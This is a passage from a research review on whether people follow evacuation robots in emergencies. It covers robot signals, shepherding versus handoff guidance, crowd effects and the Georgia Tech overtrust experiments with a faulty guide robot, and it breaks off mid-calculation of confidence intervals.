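# How a Robot's Physical Form Affects Whether People Obey It in Emergencies

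## What a person must decide when a robot gives directions in an emergency

An evacuation robot is a mobile machine that points or leads people towards an exit during a fire or other emergency. Engineers have proposed them for schools, shopping malls and tall residential blocks because exit signs and recorded announcements do not change with the position of the fire. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, recalls that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, announcements told people to return to their desks. A robot with better information could save lives, but only if people followed its directions, and it would be safe only if they stopped following them when it was wrong. Researchers have asked how much these decisions depend on the robot's body, and how much on its role, behaviour and the situation around it.

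A visitor is on the third floor of an office building when the alarm sounds and smoke gathers under the corridor ceiling. At the junction ahead, the visitor sees a waist-high robot with a lit arrow pointing left. The visitor came in from the right half an hour ago, remembers the main entrance, and can see nobody else. The robot may be steering people away from a fire that the building's detectors have reported at the entrance. Or its map may be out of date and the exit on the left may no longer exist, a failure that Wagner lists as the worst case. The visitor can't tell which is true and has a few seconds to decide whether to follow the arrow or head for the main entrance.

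| | The robot's direction is right | The robot's direction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows** | Warranted reliance: the person leaves by a safe route | Misplaced reliance: the person walks towards danger or a dead end |
| **The person does not follow** | Undue resistance: the person passes up a safe route | Warranted refusal: the person avoids the robot's mistake |

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants, and it leads to the outcome in the top right cell. Undue resistance, also called distrust or undertrust, means refusing a robot that is reliable enough to follow. Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with the robot's reliability.

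A visitor who follows a robot down an unsafe route has not necessarily overtrusted it. If a wrong turn would be equally harmful either way, following is the better choice whenever the robot's route is more likely to be safe than the remembered one, given everything the visitor has seen. For example, if the robot's route has a 95% chance of being safe and the remembered route has an 80% chance, the visitor does better to follow, even though the robot's route will be unsafe one time in twenty. If the smoke is visibly thicker in the direction the robot indicates, or the same robot got lost on the way to the meeting room, its route is less likely to be safe, and a visitor who follows just as readily as before is overtrusting it.

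In the table, a design that only makes the robot more persuasive moves people from the bottom row to the top row in both columns. This helps people who would otherwise have ignored a working robot, but harms those whom a faulty one misdirects. Wagner wants evacuation robots to act with authority, but would rather have no robots than robots that might add to the danger. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) is more cautious, citing overtrust, legal liability and ethical concerns to argue for robots that guide nobody and keep out of the way of people leaving.

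### Trust, compliance and obedience

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) cites a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Compliance is the behaviour of doing what a robot asks or directs when one could refuse.

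A person may follow a robot without trusting it at all, because the other corridor is dark or a colleague has already set off behind it. Another may trust the robot completely and still turn back to look for a child. Ullrich and colleagues treat a person's use of a system as a proxy for trust, but concede that some of what looks like trust may be mindless habit. Wagner also measures trust by the share of people who follow, but points out that an evacuee may start following a robot and then change their mind.

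Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, use the term "justified trust" for confidence in a machine that performs as people expect and gives them enough information to understand what it is doing. A test in which the robot is always right cannot distinguish justified trust from blind trust, because a visitor who would follow any machine will also look sensible.

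Obedience is compliance with an order from someone or something placed in authority. People who follow an arrow on a robot in a lobby are only complying, but if the building's management has made the robot a fire warden and it orders people out, those who leave are obeying. The same robot could be used in both cases, so its role needs to be considered separately from its form.

### What "physical form" covers

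Robots usually differ in several ways at once, so it helps to define each one separately. Embodiment means having a physical body rather than being only a voice or a figure on a screen. Physical presence means being in the same place as the person, so a robot seen on video has a body but is not physically present. Size affects whether people can see the robot over a crowd and how much of the corridor it blocks. Movement includes gestures and travel. In shepherding, one robot travels with evacuees all the way to an exit. In a handoff, stationary robots each direct evacuees to the next robot or to the exit, so evacuees must decide again at every junction, sometimes with the next robot out of view.

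Markings of role are the beacon lights, signs, colours and lettering that identify a machine as emergency equipment or police property. They are physical features, but they also indicate the robot's role. A painted word doesn't change the mechanics, but it may lead people to think that somebody in charge has authorised the robot. People may also wonder whether the robot steers itself or is teleoperated, meaning that a person controls it from a distance.

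Human-likeness is how closely a robot's visible features resemble a person's. A designer controls these features but not how human the robot seems to an observer, and the two are easy to confuse. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses "anthropomimesis" for human-like features that a developer designs in and "anthropomorphism" for human-like qualities that a user perceives.

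Researchers usually measure those features with the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT), which Phillips, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *What is Human-like?* (2018). It scores robots from 0, not at all human-like, to 100, indistinguishable from a person. According to Paul Marks in *Communications of the ACM*, the team showed photographs of 200 robots to 98 people, who rated how human-like each one looked. More than 1,000 others then recorded which of 18 features each robot had, such as eyes, hair, arms, legs or wheels. The team used both sets of answers to build an algorithm that predicts a robot's score from its features alone.

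*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) lists scores from across the range. Toyota's Human Support Robot, a household machine with one gripper arm, scores 9.85. Nao, a doll-sized robot that walks on two legs, scores 45.92. Nadine, a robot built to pass for a woman, scores 96.95, the highest of the 251 robots now in the database.

The score has limits that matter to someone who meets a robot in a corridor. Small facial details affect it a good deal. A robot with a head, face, nose and eyes scores 23.7, and adding eyebrows raises that to 30.1. Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist whom Marks interviewed, objected that photographs on a white background show neither motion nor scale. In a 2018 talk announced by Robohub, Bertram Malle, one of ABOT's creators, argued that a single scale from low to high is wrong and that body, face and surface need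 separate dimensions. Two robots with the same score can therefore look quite different.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoSIP*, have since extended the collection to 300 robots and used a different scale, which measures whether people believe, from a robot's looks, that it can take in information and respond to them. This is closer to what the visitor must decide, which is whether the robot has detected the fire. Neither scale measures whether a robot looks as if it has the right to give directions.

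### How people leave buildings when there is no robot

People already have habits in emergencies before a robot gives them directions, and fire researchers have documented these for decades. Gwynne, Templeton and Spearpoint, in *Appendix B1*, reviewed the evidence for *Means of escape in residential buildings*, a British government research report that followed the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire. They write that most people in danger take in what information they can find, judge the risk and act on that judgement. Panic can happen but rarely dominates, and researchers have largely abandoned the assumption, common until the 1980s, that people would panic. Kinkel, van der Wal and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in Human Behaviour in Fires Research*, similarly report that people misread or ignore signs of fire, overlook exit signs, walk through smoke and help one another. Studies of the World Trade Center,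 the Station nightclub and Grenfell support these findings.

Delay is a more common problem than panic. *Evaluating the Human Factor on the Fireground*, published by Fire Engineering, reports a 2005 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attack waited six minutes on average before deciding to head downstairs. At the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in 1977, many patrons stayed at their tables while smoke came into the room. An evidence review published by NatCen, a British research institute, found that people in high-rise housing who recognise the signs of a fire look for confirmation, get dressed and collect relatives before they leave. A robot may first have to get people moving at all, before it tells them which way to go.

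Other people strongly influence which exit a person chooses. *Investigating Exit Choice in Built Environment Evacuation combining Immersive Virtual Reality* (Lovreglio, Dillies and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which evacuees followed a single actor who walked against the exit signs. In *Exit choice during evacuation is influenced by both the size and proportion of the egressing crowd*, by Kinateder and Warren, volunteers in headsets walked to one of two exits among 10 or 20 virtual people. In the crowd of 10, volunteers joined the majority more often the larger it was. In the crowd of 20, they tended to avoid the busier exit if the doors were narrow, but not if they were wide. When the entire crowd went one way, volunteers usually followed, even through narrow doors. Each of the study's three experiments had only 15 participants, all from a student pool.

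People also tend to leave the way they came in. They "move towards the familiar", as Gwynne and colleagues put it, and typically try an unknown route only when staff intervene or they lose their other options. In a mock furniture store, according to Lovreglio and colleagues, 71% left by the door they had entered through. However, Codling and Bode (2013), in *Human exit route choice in virtual crowd evacuations*, found no inherent preference for familiar routes in a simulated building. The results of a later experiment by Lovreglio and colleagues fall in between. They told volunteers that they were trying out virtual meetings, then set off a fire alarm in a virtual room with three exits. Unfamiliarity and smoke each made an exit less attractive, but neither determined the choice on its own, and neither did distance or the number of people using the exit. A few minutes in a virtual room creates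 only weak familiarity, so the evidence from real fires and drills deserves more weight. A visitor is therefore likely to favor the entrance they remember, though a good enough reason could still persuade them to go another way.

Gwynne and colleagues note that the perceived authority of a source affects how credible people find its information, and that people rely most on the actions of others when nobody authoritative has told them anything. *Agent Based Models Of Social Behaviour And Communication In Evacuations* (2024) adds that willingness to follow advice depends on the relationship between the giver and the receiver. A robot is hard to place in these terms because it is not a friend or a fellow evacuee, and it counts as staff only if people accept it as such.

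### Why calm results may not carry over

Most of what researchers know about robots and compliance comes from volunteers who were in no danger. Wagner argues that emergencies set off fight-or-flight responses that change how people decide, but only when people believe the threat is real. Ethics boards rightly limit how far an experimenter can go to create that belief. Wagner's group filled a hallway with artificial smoke in a 2016 experiment, but participants in a staged emergency still know they signed up for a study, and news of it spreads across a campus within days.

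Fear could make people either more or less likely to follow a robot. Under a stress-inducing treatment, Codling and Bode's participants more often made choices that slowed their own escape, and they were less likely to abandon a congested exit once they had started towards it. A frightened visitor might likewise keep following a robot, or keep heading for the entrance they remember. Smoke can also disorient people. *Subjective individuals’ perception during evacuation in road tunnels* (2023) describes two full-scale trials in road tunnels, where 69% of participants in one tunnel and 37% in the other reported losing their bearings in dense smoke. Most said they had used the evacuation signs to choose their path.

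Experiments also have demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to do what they think is expected. Someone whom a researcher has just asked to follow a robot to a meeting room may well assume that the experiment is about following robots. Repeated trials are also a problem, because Lovreglio and colleagues' volunteers changed their priorities after the first alarm, whereas a real evacuee hears only one alarm. Drills are an imperfect substitute for real evacuations too. *Where Drills Differ from Evacuations* (Kinateder, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared 93 planned drills with 23 unplanned evacuations in Canadian office buildings and found differences in timing and in outcomes such as total evacuation time.

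Laboratory work still has some value. Kinateder and Warren cite several studies in which people behaved much the same in virtual and physical versions of a scenario, but the physical version was usually a simulation too.

### Three bodies of evidence

Evacuation experiments come closest to reproducing the visitor's choice. Researchers can keep the building and the alarm the same, vary the robot's arms or its past errors, and count how many people follow it. But this control makes the experiments less realistic. Wagner thinks isolating all the relevant variables is practical only in simulation, and in 2021 he knew of only one evacuation experiment outside his own laboratory that had used a physical robot with human subjects.

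Studies of robot authority test whether people obey a robot's orders when there is no emergency. A robot tells people to continue a task they would rather stop, or to do something they find objectionable, and researchers record who refuses and after how much prompting. Such studies are suited to comparing a robot with a human in the same role. They are less informative about escape, where obeying may serve a person's own interest. The experimenter's authority also always backs the robot's to some degree.

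Police and security deployments involve real stakes and people who never volunteered, which both kinds of experiment lack. But they offer no comparison, because nobody can rerun an armed standoff with a smaller robot or without one. The records also often come from the agency that sent the robot. The robot is frequently controlled remotely and arrives with officers close by, so someone who surrenders may be obeying the officers rather than the robot.

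## Designing a robot whose directions evacuees understand and follow

An evacuee can follow a robot's arrow only after noticing it and working out what it means. Alarms may drown out speech, smoke may hide a small screen, and few people have met a robot that gives directions. Evacuees who understand the direction may still follow a crowd running the other way. Researchers have mostly studied understanding and compliance separately, first asking people what they think a robot means and then counting how many go where it points.

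### Two early designs in a virtual mall

Robinette and Howard (2012), in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, built a virtual shopping mall with three exits and two robots to guide people out. One robot was about as tall as an adult, with red stripes, a fire department logo and standard exit signs on its sides. The other was a white cylinder with "EXIT" written on its body and a three-dimensional arrow on top. Fifteen volunteers, all male students, each completed seven scenarios on their own computers. One scenario had no robot, and in each of the other six, one of the robots led the way to one of the exits. In every scenario, the volunteer walked to the back of the mall, where smoke and a message to evacuate appeared.

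Every volunteer followed a robot at least twice, and five followed in all six scenarios. Volunteers rated the robot with fire markings and the white robot almost the same, with average scores between 5.1 and 5.6 out of 7, although Robinette and Howard had expected the one with fire markings to do better. One volunteer thought the striped robot looked like a candy cane, and another compared the white one to a trash can.

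The volunteers had more serious complaints about where the robots went. Four said they lost trust when a robot passed a clearly marked exit on the way to a more distant one. Six said they followed only until they knew the mall, then took whichever way seemed fastest. Two thought the robots behaved differently, although both ran the same program. Fifteen students are too few to show that the designs were equally good, and by the seventh fire the students knew the building far better than most evacuees would.

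Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2013), in *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency*, made both robots red so they would show up better in smoke, and added arms that could make the gestures emergency responders use. In their model of the evacuee's choice, ignoring the robot and searching for an exit alone loses 5 points, following it to safety loses none, and following it into danger loses 20. If *p* is the probability that the robot's guidance is safe, following has an expected loss of 20(1 − *p*), which is less than the 5 points lost by searching alone whenever *p* is above 0.75.

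These figures are only illustrative, but they help explain why people refuse. Someone who has just watched the robot pass an exit may put *p* below 0.75, and a clearer signal or a reason for the detour might raise it. For a parent looking for a child, leaving has a large extra downside, however high *p* is.

### Signs, arms and distance

In *Assessment of Robot Guidance Modalities Conveying Instructions to Humans in Emergency Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2014) compared six versions of a simulated robot on a wheeled base 42 centimetres tall. They recruited 192 people online and showed each person one version, either nearby or far down a hallway. Each person watched four short videos, in which the robot signalled them to go left, go forward, turn around or stay where they were, and then chose the signal's meaning from a list.

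The bare base could only turn towards the correct direction and swivel from side to side, or spin on the spot to mean "stay". A tablet computer on top of the base displayed arrows and words that changed with the instruction. Robots with arms waved them in the direction of travel. Every version except the bare base also carried a fixed sign with the words "Emergency Guide Robot".

| Version of the robot | Instructions understood |
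|---|---|
| Bare base | 28.1% |
| Fixed sign only | 18.0% |
| One arm | 59.4% |
| Tablet | 60.9% |
| Two arms | 71.1% |
| Two arms and tablet | 75.8% |

The tablet and the single arm had nearly the same overall score for different reasons. Everyone who saw the tablet up close found the answer easy. Nobody in the far group could make out an instruction, and most of that group did not notice that the robot had a screen. The single arm performed more evenly across the two distances, but people struggled to tell whether it was pointing towards or away from them, and one arm can't make a standard gesture for "stop". A second arm helped with both problems. The robot could wave both arms together, as airport ground crews do, or cross them to mean "stay".

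A robot with two arms and a tablet therefore has a signal for each distance, which is the main reason it performed best. However, its lead over two arms alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.396). The tablet faced away from viewers whenever the robot turned to point left or forward, so people lost sight of the text when they needed it. Screens on several sides might fix this. Robinette and colleagues chose the far distance because nobody could read a tablet from there, so the results are not evidence against a much larger display.

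The robot's arm movements had to be large and resemble a gesture people already knew, but the arms themselves did not need to look human. Some participants called them "antennas", "cranes" or "tentacles" and understood the instructions just as well.

The fixed sign seems to have made the robot's directions harder to understand because it partly covered the camera, which people had been using to tell which way the robot was facing. The difference from the bare base narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), but participants' comments support this explanation. A designer who adds a label or a smooth casing should therefore check that people can still tell the robot's front from its back.

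Some instructions were also harder to convey than others. Across all six versions, people understood "left" 65.6% of the time but "turn around" only 39.6%. This gap is worrying because people walking towards a fire need to turn around.

### The same signals on a screen, on film and in person

Simulated robots are cheap to test, but people might interpret real ones differently. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016) built four of the designs to check this in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*. They compared 64 people who had watched the simulated robots with 64 who watched films of the real robots and 48 who stood in front of the real robots in an office building. They left the tablet-only robot out of the physical test because people could not read the tablet from a distance.

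For most designs, the setting made little difference. People understood the bare base 41% of the time in simulation, 33% on film and 41% in person. They understood the robot with two arms and a tablet about 92% of the time in all three settings. The exception was the robot with two arms and no tablet, which people understood 83% of the time in simulation, 80% on film and only 56% in person.

About two-thirds of that drop came from the instruction to turn around. The 16 people who saw this robot in person had lined up along a wall, and only two understood that it was directing them backwards. The others saw it pointing at them but saw no route behind them. Five thought it wanted them to follow, five thought they should stay, and four thought it was beckoning them forward. Robinette and colleagues treat the result as an accident of their set-up, but the same problem could occur in real buildings,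 where people may not notice that a plain door leads to an exit and may think the robot is pointing at the wall.

People who could not understand the robot looked for clues in details that were not meant as signals. The base had a small green light that showed up brightly on film, and some viewers of the bare robot thought it meant "go forward" or "follow me". Others read meaning into the robot's slight drift to one side as it stopped. Viewers who could see the arms move ignored the light. An evacuation robot therefore needs one obvious signal, and its designers should remove or cover anything else that might look like one.

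The agreement between settings suggests that designers can test signals on a screen before they build anything, as long as they later check them in the actual building. But participants in these tests only had to say what the robot meant. They didn't have to follow its directions, and a person may understand an arrow and still go the other way. A later experiment showed people similar signals in a smoky corridor, using a robot that the Georgia Tech Research Institute describes as brightly lit with red LEDs, with white arms for pointers.

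### Leading people or pointing the way

A designer also has to decide whether the robot should travel with evacuees. A shepherding robot leads them all the way to the exit, so it must avoid obstacles, keep up a reasonable speed and detect whether anyone is still behind it. Handoff robots only have to reach their junctions and point. Wagner notes that they don't need to climb stairs, and that an evacuee may notice a second robot if the first one fails. But they can't help anyone who becomes confused between two junctions. He thinks they suit open spaces such as sports venues better than hotels with short, winding corridors, and are less suitable for fires because smoke may hide the next robot.

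Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, compared the two methods in a simulated office with 480 people recruited online. They assigned 60 people to each of eight conditions, which differed in the method used, whether a crowd was present, and whether the robot had made an earlier mistake.

Participants first practised moving around a different virtual building. A robot with two arms then led them to a meeting room. In half of the conditions it went straight there, and in the other half it first made a figure of eight around an office. In pilot tests, 64% of people had rated the robot that took the detour as a bad guide. In the meeting room, participants answered a question about the robot's performance.

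Then an emergency warning appeared with a 40-second countdown. In the shepherding conditions, the robot waited at the door, gestured to the right and led the way, stopping or coming closer if the participant did not follow. In the handoff conditions, three identical robots stood at junctions along the same route, and the first pointed to the next at the far end of the corridor. In the crowd conditions, computer-controlled figures ran to the left as soon as the emergency began. The exits on both sides were equally far away and out of sight.

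| Situation | Followed a shepherding robot | Followed handoff robots | Difference between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crowd, no earlier mistake | 75% | 27% | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| No crowd, earlier mistake | 60% | 19% | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Crowd, no earlier mistake | 45% | 2% | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Crowd, earlier mistake | 12% | 3% | Not significant (p = 0.148) |

In three of the four situations, the share of people who followed the robot was more than 40 percentage points higher with shepherding. In the fourth, a crowd contradicted a robot that had already got lost, and so few people followed either kind of robot that the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

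Fewer participants followed the robot when there was a crowd, under both methods. The share who followed a shepherding robot fell by 30 percentage points if the robot had made no mistake and by 48 if it had. Nayyar and Wagner did not test these differences for significance because a running crowd gives participants information they would otherwise lack. In the handoff conditions with a crowd, around nine in ten participants went with the crowd. Volunteers in Kinateder and Warren's experiments also usually joined a virtual crowd when all of it was heading to one exit.

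The robot had the same virtual body in all eight conditions, yet the share of people who followed it ranged from 2% to 75%, so its looks can't explain any of that variation. Looks may still matter, since Nayyar and Wagner didn't test their effect. The advantage of shepherding does depend on the robot's body in one sense, because a fixed sign or a ceiling speaker can't accompany someone to the exit or come back for them.

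It is less clear which part of shepherding persuaded people. Unlike the handoff robots, the shepherding robot moved, stayed close and reacted when someone held back. Participants may also have recognised it as the robot that had just guided them, and been confused by three copies. An experiment could separate these explanations by using a robot that moved but did not react, or a stationary robot that called after people who walked away.

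The crowd was also artificial. Its members ran at a fixed speed towards an exit they seemed to know about. Nayyar and Wagner (2023) concede in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that real crowds are unlikely to behave like this, because most emergencies begin with confusion while people look for information. A hesitant crowd might have less influence than the simulated one, and a robot that arrived during the confusion might face no opposition from the crowd.

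Robots may not need to persuade everybody. Robinette and Howard report that, in earlier modelling, somewhere between 30% and 80% of evacuees had to trust guide robots before survival improved significantly. The handoff robots in Nayyar and Wagner's simulation fell short of that range even without a crowd. The shepherding robot exceeded 30% in every situation except the one with both a crowd and an earlier mistake.

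### When a real alarm sounds

Physical experiments by Wagner's group at Penn State University have produced more favourable results for handoffs. As of 2021, Wagner knew of just one physical-robot experiment by another group, in which the robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees.

In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning in a study of 112 people, who were either alone or in groups. Robots guided them by either shepherding or handoffs, and 95.28% of participants followed the robots to a more distant and less familiar exit. People took about the same time to set off under both methods, but the total evacuation time was shorter with several robots.

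The same researchers describe the shepherding condition in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023). An experimenter met each of 14 participants, introduced them to a four-wheeled robot with two arms, then left. The robot led the participant to a cubicle to read an article. After four minutes, an experimenter set off the smoke alarms, and the robot turned towards the door and gestured at it. Participants could go back the way they had come in or follow the robot to the other exit. Both exits had ordinary exit signs. Twelve of the 14 followed the robot. A person controlled the robot remotely, so the experiment tested how people react to shepherding but not whether a robot could do it unaided.

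The large gap between the two methods in the simulation can't have carried over to this building, because only about five people in the whole series declined to follow. In the simulation, nearly three quarters of participants had ignored the handoff robots, even without a crowd or an earlier mistake. The result for speed also conflicts with Wagner's 2021 statement that shepherding had reduced evacuation time more than handoffs in simulation experiments. One plausible reason is that people walking between stationary robots can go at their own pace, while people following a shepherding robot can go no faster than the robot.

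The 95% figure probably overstates how many people would follow the robot in a real fire. The robot had just guided participants correctly, on an experimenter's instructions, and nothing in the building contradicted it. Participants may have thought that following it again was part of the study, an example of demand characteristics. Nayyar and Wagner planned further trials in which actors would ignore the robot's directions or the robot would change its directions halfway through. A trial with actors would show whether a physical robot loses as many followers to other people as the simulated one did. Until there are such results, 95% is best read as the share of people who will follow a working robot when nobody else is heading another way.

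### Predicting how evacuees will move

Researchers can't stage an alarm in every building, so the Penn State group has used its recordings to build models that predict an evacuee's next position from the recent positions of the evacuee and the robot. A planner could use such a model to estimate how long pupils would take to follow a robot out of a school, or to make simulated bystanders move more realistically than if they all ran at a fixed speed.

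Nayyar and colleagues used software to locate each participant's left ankle in every frame of video from cameras in the corridors, then converted the ankle's position in the image into a position on the floor. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the participant's position a quarter of a second ahead. To test the model, they trained it on 11 of the 12 people who had followed the robot and compared its predictions with the path of the twelfth, repeating this until each person had been left out once. The average error was 9.9 centimetres.

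That is less impressive than it sounds, because a person walking at a normal pace covers only about 30 centimetres in a quarter of a second. When the researchers applied the model to five people from an online study set in a different, simulated building, the average error rose to 6.7 metres, enough for a prediction to place someone in the wrong corridor. They attribute some of this error to noisy camera calibration. The buildings' scale and people's walking speeds also differed between the two settings.

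The model describes how followers walk but can't predict who will refuse, because the researchers left out the two participants who did not follow the robot. A planner using it to estimate evacuation times would need to get the share of followers from another source, and in experiments so far that share has ranged from 2% to 95%, depending on the situation.

### Pace, distance and getting out of the way

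People who are willing to evacuate may still want to delay. *Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 20 volunteers in a simulated school filled with smoke. The volunteers had three minutes to get out and could earn money by collecting items on the way, but they lost it all if they ran out of time. Each played two rounds with a cylindrical robot as tall as a person. In one round, a "nudging" robot headed for the exit and came back only if it lost sight of the volunteer. In the other, a "waiting" robot stayed close until the volunteer pressed a button to start the evacuation.

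In the first round, only 10% of volunteers got out in time, whichever robot they had. After one minute, those with the nudging robot still had 80% of the distance to the exit to go, compared with 89% for those with the waiting robot. In the second round, 85% escaped, and the two groups were level by the two-minute mark. The study had too few volunteers to establish whether nudging saves lives, but it suggests that a robot should take the lead with people who don't know the building. People who do know it may be better off deciding for themselves.

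The volunteers' comments show that a robot's position affects whether people stay with it. Seven said they felt pressure to keep up with the nudging robot as it pulled ahead. Eleven complained that the waiting robot blocked their way or trapped them as they came out of a room. The robots' top speed was the same as the volunteers', but many volunteers thought the robots were slow, probably because they kept stopping to avoid collisions. Thirteen of the 20 stopped following once they could see the exit, which is sensible if the exit is safe. If there is fire behind it, the robot needs a clear signal to stop people before they reach the door.

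A shepherding robot also has to stay visible around corners. *Robot Guided Evacuation with Viewpoint Constraints* (2024) describes a flying robot that plans its path based on what the follower can see and prior knowledge of the building's turns. The paper reports tests in simulation and with a human evacuee in a real corridor. The method assumes that the follower will cooperate, so the work does not address how to persuade an unwilling person to follow.

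Many robots in a building, such as those that clean floors or deliver parcels, won't guide people out, but they still need to do something when the alarm sounds. *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, a study from the University of Bristol, placed 56 participants in a virtual hotel corridor 2.2 metres wide with four such robots. Each participant evacuated four times, and each time the robots behaved differently. They pulled over to the side, drove out in a line along the wall, stopped where they were, or took the shortest path down the middle. For half of the participants, the corridor also had niches where the robots could hide.

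Participants most preferred robots that pulled over, followed by those that drove along the wall, those that stopped, and those that took the shortest path. When there were niches to hide in, the minimum distance between people and a hiding robot increased from 0.81 to 1.66 metres. People felt more delayed by robots driving along the wall when there were empty niches nearby, although they moved no differently. The researchers suggest that people expected the robots to use the niches and judged them more harshly when they did not.

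The study measured comfort and walking paths, not compliance, and its participants were all aged 18 to 34. But it raises a problem for buildings that have both cleaning robots and guide robots. Evacuees who see a cleaning robot driving towards an exit might mistake it for a guide, just as viewers of the bare wheeled base mistook a green light for an instruction. A cleaning robot that pulled over and stayed still would not give that impression.

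### Choosing how the robot will lead

For a building with long, clear corridors, the physical experiments support using handoffs. Nearly everyone followed the directions, people got out faster, and the robots are simpler to build. Each robot should be within sight of the one before it, since evacuees who can't see the next robot may become confused or slow down. Two arms are worth their cost at these distances, while a tablet is useful mainly to people who stop beside the robot to read it.

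Shepherding makes more sense where smoke or bends in the corridor would hide the next robot, or where other people are likely to be heading the wrong way. In the simulation, it was the only method that a substantial share of people, though fewer than half, still followed when a crowd contradicted it. Shepherding is also harder to engineer, because its effectiveness depends on trust, and people may stop trusting a robot that gets stuck behind a chair or wanders in a circle.

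A robot may find it easier to direct people before the crowd starts moving another way. If it is already in place when the alarm sounds, it could direct the first few people, and those behind might follow them. Staff could also give others someone to follow by walking out with the robot. Both ideas are plausible because people tend to follow a crowd, and a drill would be an inexpensive way to test them.

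## Checking whether people will follow a robot that is wrong

Unlike the robot that led people out of the Penn State building, the robot in an earlier Georgia Tech experiment, which Wagner helped to run, sometimes gave people a reason to doubt it. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes how the robot guided volunteers to a meeting room, badly in half of the cases, before the researchers filled the corridor with smoke. All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot out. This surprised the researchers, because in their simulations a single failure had put many people off following.

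### The smoke experiment

The robot had a red base with four wheels, a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" and two arms holding LED-lit wands, Paul Robinette told NPR in WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016). The base was a customised Pioneer P3-AT, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016). A hidden researcher controlled the robot remotely.

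Most of the volunteers were college students, and each received $10. The researchers told them they would read an article and answer questions about it, but did not mention an emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room.

Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the robot took an efficient route to the meeting room for 13 volunteers. For the other 13, it went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice before reaching the right one. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, each volunteer then sat in the meeting room with the door closed, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway the volunteer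 had come in by with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was in the smoky hallway with its red LEDs on and its white arms pointing towards the back of the building. The sign on its side, unlit during the walk, was now lit. The volunteer could follow the robot to a back exit they had never used, which had no exit sign, or leave by the familiar front door, which had one. Everyone in both groups followed the robot.

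The main experiment tested whether people would follow a robot that had been wrong earlier, not one that was plainly wrong at the time. The back exit was a real exit, and Gizmodo pointed out that volunteers might have thought the robot was programmed to choose the best way out, for instance if the fire was near the front door. Smoke in the hallway they had come in by made that more plausible, so following the robot could still have been the better choice despite the detour.

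### When the robot broke down or pointed to a dark room

After all 26 volunteers followed the robot, the researchers ran three small exploratory variants with another 16 to find out what would stop people from following it. In two of these, the robot stopped moving before the emergency, and an experimenter told volunteers that it had broken down. Wagner's slides list a "broken" and an "immobilized" robot separately, with five people in the immobilised group, which leaves five for the broken one. In the third variant, the robot made its mistake during the emergency, when it pointed six volunteers towards a dark room that was partly blocked by furniture and had no visible exit.

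Robinette told NPR that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two stayed beside it, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter there what was going on. In the dark-room variant, according to Gizmodo, two people squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood with the robot until the researchers came to get them, and two left by the marked exit. Subtracting these six people and the 26 in the main experiment leaves ten in the two variants with a breakdown, nine of whom followed the robot.

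| Group | Volunteers | Followed the robot | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient guidance | 13 | 13 | 75% to 100% |
| Faulty guidance | 13 | 13 | 75% to 100% |
| Robot broken or immobilised | 10 | 9 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| Robot pointed to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 4% to 78% |

In the dark-room test, two of the six participants went where the robot was pointing, two stood still, and two took the safe way out. Robinette, Li and colleagues group the first four together when they note that most people did not take the safe way out. The two who stood still may have been waiting for a better instruction, or for someone to end the experiment. In a real fire, standing still in the smoke could also kill them, but it is a different mistake from obeying a robot and needs a different remedy. All six participants said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

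Following the robot is harder to explain as good judgement in the two breakdown variants, because an experimenter had just told the volunteers that it did not work. Some may have concluded that somebody had since repaired it, especially if they saw its sign light up and its arms start to point. Others may have had no better idea of where to go. With nine followers out of ten, we can be fairly confident that more than half of such people would follow, but we cannot conclude much more.

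The volunteers who faced the dark room saw something different from the others when they chose. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers wrote that errors during the emergency were the only thing they had found that stopped people from following. The numbers fit this and justify further study, but six people are too few to estimate how many would refuse.

### How much 26 out of 26 can establish

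A result of 100% looks conclusive, but both groups were small. Suppose that a share *p* of all people similar to these volunteers would follow the robot. The chance that *n* of them would all follow is then *pⁿ*. When everybody in a sample follows, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from the value of *p* at which *pⁿ* equals 0.025 up to 100%. The lower limit is therefore

0.025^(1/*n*), which is 0.868 when *n* = 26 and 0.753 when *n* = 13.

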